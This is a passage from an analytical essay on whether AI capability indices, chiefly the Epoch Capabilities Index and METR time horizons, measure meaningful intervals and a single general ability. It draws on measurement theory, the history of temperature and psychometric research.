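Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of very hard items. They propose keeping the present rubrics and adding a second set, from 5 to 10 and above, for items that GPT-4o has rated 5+. They expect the scores of weaker models to change little, since those models would fail nearly all the new items. Scores above 5 could change considerably, because they would be based on items at those levels for the first time.

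## What is left when the scale is fixed only by comparison

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets its values entirely from comparisons among models and benchmarks, whereas demand levels come from a written rubric and time horizons from a clock. People use the ECI to say that one advance was bigger than another, or that progress has sped up. Such claims make sense only if the gaps between index values mean something, and that depends on how much the values could change without contradicting any benchmark result.

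### Which comparisons survive a change of scale

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers lose no information about the things measured:

| Type of scale | Example | Allowed changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any that keep different things different | Which things share a number |
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Any that keep the order | Order |
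| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Shifting and stretching | Order and ratios of gaps |
| Ratio | Mass in kilograms | Stretching only | Order, ratios of gaps and ratios of amounts |

For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. But the gap from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the gap from 30 to 40, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit.

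In the September 2026 edition of the index, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2, GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6. The first gap is about twice the second. Here are the same models on two other scales:

| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 5 | First gap ÷ second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 126.2 | 150 | 161.6 | 2.1 |
| Shifted and stretched | −0.19 | 1 | 1.58 | 2.1 |
| Doubling every 5 ECI points | 0.04 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.24 |

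Shifting or stretching the scale leaves the ratio of the gaps unchanged, but the change in the last row makes the second gap about four times the first while keeping the models in the same order. The resulting scale is plausible, since according to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

So the index is an interval scale only if there is a reason to prefer the first two rows to the third. Epoch AI needs such a reason because it treats a change in the index's slope over time as a sign of faster or slower progress.

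Some useful claims need only the order. In the September edition, the first Meta model to score above GPT-4 was Llama 3.1 405B, which came out 16 months later. Those 16 months stay the same under any order-preserving change, because the calendar supplies the unit. (The two models' intervals overlap, so the order itself is uncertain here.)

### Amounts of mass and ratios of mass

A conventional unit does not make a quantity relational, as the earlier example of the sack of flour showed. Philosophers argue about whether mass is relational, but for a different reason.

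Absolutists hold that each thing has its own amount of mass and that ratios follow from these amounts. Comparativists hold that the ratios are basic, so that a sack of flour can have twice the mass of a sack of rice without any further fact about how much mass either has.

Shamik Dasgupta defended comparativism in *Absolutism vs. Comparativism about Quantity* (2013). He argued that if every mass doubled overnight, nobody could detect the change, because balances and other instruments would give the same results. He concluded that we should not believe in absolute masses if ratios can explain everything we observe.

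David Baker replied with an example about escape velocity. A stone thrown upwards from a planet escapes only if it is fast enough, and the required speed is higher for a more massive planet. Two universes could have the same mass ratios, distances and speeds, but with every mass doubled in the second. A stone that escapes in the first universe could fall back in the second, so the mass ratios don't determine what happens. A comparativist could answer that the stone would also escape in the second universe if gravity were half as strong there, so the difference might lie in the strength of gravity.

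Absolutists hold that a perfect duplicate of the flour would have the same mass even if nothing else existed, while comparativists hold that it would have no particular amount of mass, because there would be nothing to compare it with. So if mass is relational, that is because it depends on other massive things, not because we measure it in kilograms.

The index's anchors are as harmless as the kilogram in this respect. But masses can also be added on a balance. We can define "twice as massive" without assigning any numbers, because a sack that balances two identical sacks is twice as massive as either one. Nobody has a comparable way to add abilities. Two copies of a model don't make one model with twice the ability, and both may make the same mistakes.

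A consistent trade-off between two quantities may substitute for a way to add amounts. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that such a trade-off can make gaps meaningful. Suppose model A does as well on a hard item as model B does on an easier one. A's lead over B then matches the extra difficulty of the hard item. If model C's lead over model D matches the same extra difficulty, the two leads are equal.

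Even a perfect trade-off would leave a choice of scale. Suppose three models have odds of success of 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 on one item, and their odds have the same ratios on every other item. On a scale of log-odds, as in the Rasch model, the three models are evenly spaced. On a scale of odds, like Bradley–Terry strengths, the second gap is twice the first. Both scales predict the same results, so no result could show which gives the true size of the gaps.

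### Where the index gets its intervals

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, the essay cited earlier on chess engines and time horizons, argues that there is no current measure of AI on which equal increases represent equal improvements. He separates two steps, the first from a test result to whatever the test measures, and the second from that to what people care about.

Order can survive both steps even if the links are only approximate, but the sizes of gaps survive only if both links are nearly exact. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better. Sprint times are on a true ratio scale, and speed helps a footballer, but a footballer who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

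For the index, the first step depends on the link function, the S-curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gain from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73%, or from 73% to 88% counts as one unit of capability. The curve makes these gains equal, whereas with a straight line the last would be only about two-thirds as large as the others.

Ho and colleagues fitted benchmark results about equally well with an S-curve (R² = 0.864) and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% (R² = 0.868), so the results give little reason to prefer either. But Lewis considers the choice between such curves a fairly minor problem, because it changes small gaps more than the overall trend.

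He is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. The index can shift and stretch the curve for each benchmark, but it can't change the shape in any other way. There is no obvious reason why one shape should fit every benchmark. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are easy and half are extremely hard. As models improve, their scores will rise to about 50%, stay there for a while, and then rise again. Shifting or stretching an ordinary S-curve can't produce that plateau, where a model could improve a great deal with hardly any effect on its score.

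If we drop the shared shape and assume only that more capable models do at least as well on every item, we get what psychometricians call Mokken scaling. This can rank models but not show how large the gaps between them are, since any rescaling that preserves their order fits the results equally well. Evaluators could instead select benchmarks with equal slopes and fit a Rasch model. The gaps would then have a definite meaning in log-odds, but they would describe only success on those benchmarks. As Lewis points out, being good at answering maths questions is not the same as being good at maths.

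The psychologist Joel Michell has raised a similar challenge to all of psychometrics. He argues that whether a mental ability has the structure of a quantity is an empirical question, and that psychometricians usually just assume that it does when they represent ability as a number in their equations. Designers of classical IQ tests, for example, convert people's ranks into scores on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The gap from 85 to 100 equals the gap from 130 to 145 because the designers chose that curve, and nobody has found that the two gaps represent the same difference in intelligence.

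Michell also pointed out that perfectly precise test items would only let us rank people. If everyone above a certain ability always passed an item and everyone below it always failed, someone who passed the ten easiest items would be better than someone who passed nine, but the results wouldn't show how far apart the items were in difficulty. The intervals in ordinary tests therefore seem to come from the items' imprecision.

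Lewis's partial reply is that smooth curves can carry more information than sharp ones if success at a given ability really is a matter of chance. Chance seems a doubtful explanation for many AI tasks, because repeated runs of a model on one of METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail. The curve is then smooth mostly because the test mixes tasks that suit the model with tasks that don't, and that mix depends on who designed the test.

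Some order-preserving changes are still more sensible than others. People can often rank large gaps by size, even if they can't measure them. Lewis's example is that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly much larger. He also accepts that capability is more nearly linear in ECI than in, say, ECI to the power of 250.

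But people's impressions can differ from the index values even when the gaps are large. In a version of the index that included older models, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The step to GPT-5 is much larger than the step to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had got used to the many models released in between, or that sparse data made the older estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the gaps are mostly products of the equation, so there was never a good reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

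### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The dispute matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best ECI score over time. The score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 1.9 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

This is a ratio of gaps, so it doesn't depend on the anchors. It does depend on the intervals, because an order-preserving change to the scale can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line. It is also statistically uncertain. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration, but their method also detected one, on average, in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

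Lewis suspects that the benchmarks produced part of the acceleration. Designers make benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time, so the tests change as the models do. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Around the same time, developers began releasing reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. An index that gives more weight to reasoning tests will favour these models, just as adding a programming benchmark favours models that program well.

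Lewis found some evidence for this in Epoch AI's data. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones on average, or about twice as steep if he removes the penalty on extreme values. He would expect steeper slopes if the new tests separated the new models especially well.

Epoch AI had already looked for the acceleration elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of trend to four measures and compared how well each trend predicted later results. On three measures, the best description was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Lewis has an explanation for each result:

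| Measure | What Epoch AI found | Lewis's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Acceleration | New benchmarks favour reasoning models |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | Acceleration | METR joined two kinds of task that differ in slope |
| Mathematics index | Acceleration | Its one main benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than the others |
| WeirdML V2 | No acceleration | It is a single benchmark, so its slope can't change partway |

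His explanation for time horizons is the most detailed. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single steps in software work, and most of the rest are longer projects. Suppose one model completes 90% of single steps and another 95%. If a project requires 20 consecutive steps, the first model finishes about 12% of projects and the second about 36%. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore look like faster improvement once models reached the longer projects. METR's raw scores do rise faster from about the point where the short tasks run out.

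The time horizon may not be independent evidence of the acceleration in ECI, because the tests could have distorted both measures in similar ways.

Epoch AI has a different explanation for WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their training on these conditions, so reasoning models may not have improved as much on this test. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the speed of progress hard to detect.

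Lewis admits that his case is far from conclusive. The slopes would look the same if newer benchmarks were in fact steeper and the index had allowed for this correctly. Benchmarks that are much too easy or too hard for most of the tested models may also get low slopes because there is too little data to fit their curves.

Epoch AI seems safe in its narrower conclusion that results on several measures of mathematics and programming improved faster after reasoning models arrived. It is much less clear that capability in general sped up by a factor of about 1.9. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks where answers are hard to check automatically. A useful test would run models from before and after 2024 on the same large set of questions, covering many subjects and levels of difficulty, to see whether progress also sped up in subjects that developers did not target.

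### From 293 to 719 minutes

METR's time horizon is a ratio scale for the length of tasks, because it is measured in minutes and 60 minutes is twice as long as 30. But it doesn't follow that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable.

Lewis uses two Anthropic models to show how much this matters. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute step between them is a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5, which amounts to 293 minutes.

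On a logarithmic axis, the same step is about 1.3 doublings. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about 2.4 seconds in earlier METR data that Epoch AI used, so the rise from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 was about 13 doublings, or about ten times the latest step. On the ECI, the two Claude models are 5 points apart, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

The comparison is partly unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and horizons this long are very uncertain. With horizons for 80% success, the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier growth. But any quantity that doubles every six months grows more in the last seven months than in all the time before, so the same problem would arise with other models.

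Lewis suggests that exponential growth in the horizon may have more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets steadily harder. He can answer a question from the multiplication table almost at once, but he would need weeks with textbooks to answer one from a mathematics PhD exam. A doctoral student could answer it far sooner, yet few people would say the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. If human time grows like this, equal steps in ability would multiply the horizon by the same factor, and the logarithm of the horizon would be the better scale for ability.

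A defender of the linear axis can argue that employers pay for work by the hour, so a longer horizon might mean proportionally more useful work. This would be a good reason to use minutes to measure usefulness, but not ability. Horizon length also seems only weakly related to usefulness. Lewis notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from 20% slower to 20% faster work, with many caveats.

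### How temperature became more than a comparison

Early temperature scales had much the same difficulty. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists overcame it, and Lewis sees this history as a reason for some hope about AI.

Freezing and boiling water gave early thermometers two fixed points, much as the anchors fix the points 130 and 150 on the index. But mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both points disagreed in between, because the two liquids expand differently. Scientists could not find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature.

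In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. A mixture of equal parts should be halfway between the two temperatures, and mercury thermometers came closest to showing this. But the test assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could check without a reliable thermometer.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest test, which required thermometers of one type to agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by the work an ideal heat engine could do, so the definition didn't depend on any particular substance. Physicists could use it to correct even the best thermometers.

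AI evaluators can already run tests like Regnault's. Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The estimated rate of progress was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. These estimates are reasonably consistent, but every refit used the same S-curve and drew on the same pool of benchmarks, so the test resembles comparing mercury thermometers made of the same glass.

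Comparing different kinds of instrument is harder. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explain about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. So the two measures rank models similarly, and the gaps between models are also similar if we take the logarithm of the time horizon. Without the logarithm, the time horizon grows exponentially while the capability estimates rise in a straight line, which is a much larger disagreement than the one between mercury and alcohol thermometers.

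Lewis also points out that AI has few fixed points that don't depend on the models, and that people agree less about which AI systems are more capable than about which things are hotter. AI models are easier to study than people, though, because they don't get tired and researchers can reset them and repeat a test as often as they like.

Above all, capability measurement lacks a theory that could do what Kelvin's did for temperature. Lewis thinks the fairly regular relation between a language model's prediction errors and the computing power used to train it might be a starting point. Ho and colleagues looked for a similar relation between capability and computing power within three families of Llama models. They estimated that a tenfold increase in computing power would raise the score by about 11 ECI points in the Llama 2 family but only about 7 in the Llama 3.1 family. This difference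 doesn't rule out a general law, since different substances also need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree. But physicists can measure heat separately from temperature, whereas the index is the only evidence for these capability gains.

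## Whether a general ability exists in each model

Thermometers improved because there was one quantity, temperature, for all of them to measure. It is less clear that AI models have a single general capability. The main reason to think they do is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and programming, as for benchmarks of the same kind (0.68 compared with 0.79).

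A general ability that each model has in some amount would explain this pattern, but so would several other things.

### Causes and summaries

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden set out a realist standard: a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the results. Truong and Koyejo point out that if "general intelligence" is really a collection of independent abilities, no test can meet this standard for measuring it, however well the test predicts other things.

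*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden) contrasts two ways that a number can relate to test results. In the first, the number measures an attribute that causes the results. Dominant people, for example, tend to agree with statements like "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant. In the second, the number summarises the results. Researchers calculate socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise raises someone's status, but a rise in status does not cause the pay rise. Such a summary may still predict other things very well, as status does with health.

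The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) could measure an attribute that causes benchmark results, as dominance is thought to cause behavior, or it could only summarize those results, as socioeconomic status summarizes income and education. Psychometricians use the ECI's kind of equation for attributes that cause results, but a good fit doesn't show that such an attribute exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people toss coins and the researcher treats the tosses as answers to test items. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly, even though nobody has an ability to toss heads.

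Correlations between tests also cannot show whether an attribute comes in degrees, because a single continuous factor and a division into two types can produce exactly the same correlations. For AI models, the two types might be those that reason at length before answering and those that don't.

### From differences between models to causes within one

Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that a factor found by comparing people need not correspond to anything within one person. Suppose people at John's level of intelligence have a 70% chance of answering an item correctly. This could mean that John would succeed on 70% of attempts if he forgot each attempt before the next, or that 70% of people at his level would always succeed and the rest would always fail. Ordinary test results fit both readings.

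Evaluators can check this for AI models, because a model can attempt the same task many times with no memory of earlier attempts. In repeated runs on METR's tasks, models mostly succeed every time on a given task or fail every time, which is closer to the second reading.

People with the same score can also fail for different reasons. John may have trouble remembering a series of patterns, while the equally intelligent Peter has trouble imagining rotated shapes. Borsboom and colleagues describe a simulation in which each person had a different structure of abilities, so one person's scores varied along one dimension, another's along two, and so on. When the researchers compared everyone at a single moment, one or two factors fitted the results very well, even though most individuals had some other structure.

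The same thing could easily happen with AI. Imagine a developer whose models each consist of three separate programs that share no parts. One does arithmetic, one translates and one solves puzzles. The developer always divides the training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) equally among them:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1 | 10 | 100 |
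| Arithmetic | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Translation | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Puzzles | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The three scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor accounts for all the differences in scores between these models. But deleting the translation program would not affect the arithmetic or puzzle scores. The common factor is the training budget, which is a fact about each model's history. A copy of the large model would get the same scores even though nobody had trained it.

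Training compute meets a literal reading of Borsboom's standard, since it exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores, but nobody would call it an ability. To show that models have a general ability, a realist therefore has to find a common cause of the scores inside the model.

Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, responds to the philosopher Weinberger, who argued that if differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores, then changing John's intelligence must change John's scores, so the cause has to operate within people after all. Borsboom replied that John's position on a scale of general intelligence can change either because John changes or because everybody else does. If John is one standard deviation above the average and the average rises by that amount, he is now average, even though he still solves the same 40 items. By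 contrast, whether John smokes does not depend on anyone else, so he could be a smoker even if he were the last person alive.

This reply shows that a causal claim about differences between people is consistent, but it makes general intelligence a relational property, like being the tallest person in a village. Borsboom himself finds this reading unsatisfying and says it cannot support standard practices in psychology. Researchers who look for the neural basis of personality, for example, are looking for something inside each person.

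Weinberger's condition also isn't enough to establish a general ability. In the example of the three programs, giving one model more training would raise all its scores, so the cause operates within each model's own history, but there would still be no single ability inside the model.

### How many dimensions the scores have

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the main patterns in the data behind the ECI. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The method then finds the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

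The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. In a comparison with random data of the same shape, only the second of the remaining components was larger than expected from noise, and only barely.

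That second component gives positive weight to tests of long computer tasks and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. This pattern fits Anthropic's focus on programming and agents.

Half of the variation is a lot for one number to account for, but the figure is uncertain. Most models have not been tested on most benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps from the five nearest matches in the data, which probably makes the scores look more regular than they are. In the independent reworking of the ECI, four abilities per model predicted held-out scores much better than one. A principal component is also a summary by construction, like socioeconomic status, because it is a weighted sum of scores, so finding a large one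 does not show what produced it.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve each one because customers want them all. The three-program model belongs to the contingent world. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

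The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents apparently did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. A realist can fairly reply that a general ability need not be the only one, just as athletes can differ both in general fitness and in how much they practise tennis.

A better test would be to train two models with the same compute but give one more programming data. If a general ability exists (a "deep" world), the extra data might also improve that model's translation and chemistry scores, whereas if it doesn't (a "contingent" world), those scores would stay the same or fall. The benchmark data cannot replace this experiment because they mostly compare finished models that differ in many ways. Epoch AI also kept only each model's best score across its reasoning settings, which removes one of the few kinds of variation within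 a model.

### Models that suit particular items

Averages over whole benchmarks can hide many differences. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked at individual answers from 1,348 open models on 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. They extended the Rasch model with one more term:

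$$\text{log-odds of success} = \theta_m + \beta_i - d_{mi}$$

Here θ is the model's overall performance, β is how easy the item is, and *d* is the distance between the model and the item on a two-dimensional map. The calculation places a model close to the items on which it does better than its overall performance would predict.

A variant of Phi-3-mini and a much larger DeepSeek model answered almost the same number of items correctly, 3,253 and 3,239. But on 2,158 items, or 37% of the total, only one of them was right. This is weaker evidence against a single ability than it seems, because two models that each had an independent 56% chance of answering any item correctly would differ in this way on about 49% of items.

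The results on particular tasks are harder to explain by a single general ability. If two models had the same level of a single ability, they would have the same chance of success on every item, and so about the same score on any large group of items. But Phi scored 92% and DeepSeek 56% on 250 questions about the order of adjectives, while Phi scored 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6% on 250 questions about geometric shapes. Chance alone would usually produce a difference of less than 10 points on 250 questions.

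Some of these patterns have little to do with reasoning. Web of Lies is a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, each with the answer "Yes" or "No". The model BgGPT got all 122 of the "Yes" items right and all 128 of the "No" items wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. We would expect these results from models that always gave the same answer, so their scores of 49% and 51% don't show whether either model can follow an argument.

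Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model benefited from a tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers. When they left out this contribution, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. They don't claim the new ranking is the true one. In a separate test with fewer models, a similar adjustment moved the ranking further from the one they got by scoring the full text of the answers.

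They also tested whether the map captured anything beyond these tendencies. For 100 of the models, they hid about a tenth of the answers and predicted them from the rest. The simpler method already gave each model a separate number for every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map still reduced the prediction error (log loss) by about 6%, and it helped in all ten trials. So neither one number per model nor one for each combination of task and correct answer is enough to capture how the models differ.

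These results are strong evidence that a single ability isn't the only cause of success, but a general ability could still work alongside many narrower ones. The models tested are mostly small or several generations old, and the strongest models of 2026 may be less likely to answer "Yes" to everything.

### What would favour a realist

If an estimate of a model's general ability predicted its results on new tasks, that would be some evidence that the ability exists, but only if the new tasks were very different from those used to make the estimate. Demand ratings have predicted results on new benchmarks fairly well, but they use 18 numbers to describe each item, so their success doesn't support a single general ability in particular.

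Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether models' scores on it follow their general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a given model. The published tests could also be unrepresentative, because benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them.

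A realist could also point to agreement between methods that share no items. A possible example is the close match Ho and colleagues found between their capability estimates and METR's time horizons. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks they could test. This suggests that combining benchmarks removes some of the peculiarities of each one.

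But the two methods could agree without a general ability. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 onwards, and models released far apart in time rank similarly on almost any test, as Epoch AI notes in its comparison of benchmarks. The small, medium and large models made of three programs would also rank the same on every test. Agreement would be stronger evidence of a general ability if the models were released in the same few months and trained with similar amounts of compute, and if no tasks, or close variants of them, appeared in both sets.

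A third kind of evidence is stability. If an item's difficulty and slope belong to the item, they should stay much the same when the test is given in another language or to another group of models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested this with 102 models of under 20 billion parameters and 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They ranked the problems by estimated difficulty in each language and compared the rankings.

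The average rank correlation between languages was 0.50. It was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu, though the problems were translations of each other. Slopes were much less stable, with correlations averaging about 0.10. This doesn't seem to be just noise, because the estimates within a language agreed well when Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves.

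The changes were also concentrated in particular items, so a simple correction for harder languages would not remove them. This is a problem for any index that relies on slopes, because an item's slope determines how much it counts. Reading Telugu is surely a separate ability from mathematics, as a realist can point out, but then a wrong answer to a mathematics question in Telugu doesn't show which ability the model lacked.

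Dhar and colleagues changed the language but kept the same pool of models. Splitting that pool at random is a weaker test than comparing, say, Claude models with Gemini models, because two random halves contain similar mixtures of developers and training methods. The case for a shared ability would be stronger if the same items were hard in every developer's family and separated strong models from weak ones equally well in each.

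### Changing something inside the model

The most direct evidence would come from changing a mechanism inside a model and predicting what happens to its scores. A drop on every benchmark would not be enough, because damaging a model's ability to read English would lower its scores on every test in English, even though that ability is not general intelligence.

A single ability implies a more specific pattern. Under the Rasch model, lowering a model's ability by one unit reduces its chance of success from 88% to 73% on a fairly easy item, from 50% to 27% on a harder one, and from 99% to only 97% on a very easy one. Researchers could estimate the change in ability from a few mathematics items, then predict the new scores on law or translation before running those tests. If the predictions held across unrelated subjects and for several sizes of change, separate skills would become a much less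 plausible explanation. In the three-program model, damage to the arithmetic program would not change the translation scores.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on propensities, which are tendencies such as avoiding risk. Having more of a propensity is not always better. For example, a model might have to pick the highest average payout from a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The averages are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model and a very reckless one will both choose wrongly. The researchers therefore give each item a range of propensity levels at which a model is likely to succeed, instead of a single difficulty.

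When models from six families were prompted to show more or less of each propensity, the estimated levels shifted. Estimates from one benchmark also predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone.

This is closer to what a realist needs than a correlation between finished models, because the researchers changed the prompt and measured the effect on the same systems. But they didn't change the weights, and a prompt can make a model more cautious much more easily than it can make it more capable. The experiment shows that a measured tendency can shift consistently. It doesn't identify the mechanism, and it concerns tendencies, so it is only indirect evidence about abilities.

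### Doing without a general ability

An operationalist could define general capability as a model's average success over a specified range of tasks, under specified conditions. Borsboom and colleagues object that if the test defines the attribute, each set of items defines a different attribute. A test with items *a* and *b* would then measure something different from a test with items *b* and *c*, and nobody could ask whether all three items measured the same thing. They also argue that estimating a value makes sense only if there is a true value that the estimate could get wrong.

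Defining the attribute as an average over the range of tasks answers much of this. If the range contains a million tasks, the score on any 100 of them can differ from the average, and two different random samples can both estimate it. An operationalist can therefore call a score inaccurate without supposing that anything hidden causes the answers. However, the definition gives no reason to expect success on tasks outside the range.

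The deflationist can accept these averages and explain why they rise together. Developers keep using more compute, collecting data for more kinds of work and trying to improve every benchmark that customers notice. A general index is then a useful summary, as socioeconomic status is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes the trait behind the ECI as a "propensity to get high scores across benchmarks", which does little more than describe the scores. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, as we would expect if the ECI is a summary.

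Realists have a good answer to operationalists because some definitions of a capability are plainly bad. If we defined logical reasoning as the score on the "Yes" items of Web of Lies, BgGPT would be a perfect reasoner and Hebrew-Gemma would be unable to reason at all. Almost everyone would say that this definition is wrong, but it could not be wrong if the test defined the capability.

An operationalist can say that the definition is merely useless, because it doesn't predict how BgGPT would do on other puzzles. A deflationist can add that "reasoning" already has an ordinary meaning, which this definition ignores. Both replies are reasonable, but neither explains why the definition fails to predict other results. It fails because of how BgGPT produces its answers, which was a fact about the model before anybody chose a definition or tested the model on other puzzles.

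So the realist seems to be right that a model that works out an answer differs internally from one that always says "Yes". This difference supports realism about particular abilities much more than realism about a single general ability. A model might use one method for logic puzzles, another for proofs and a third for translation, and there would still be good and bad definitions of each ability.
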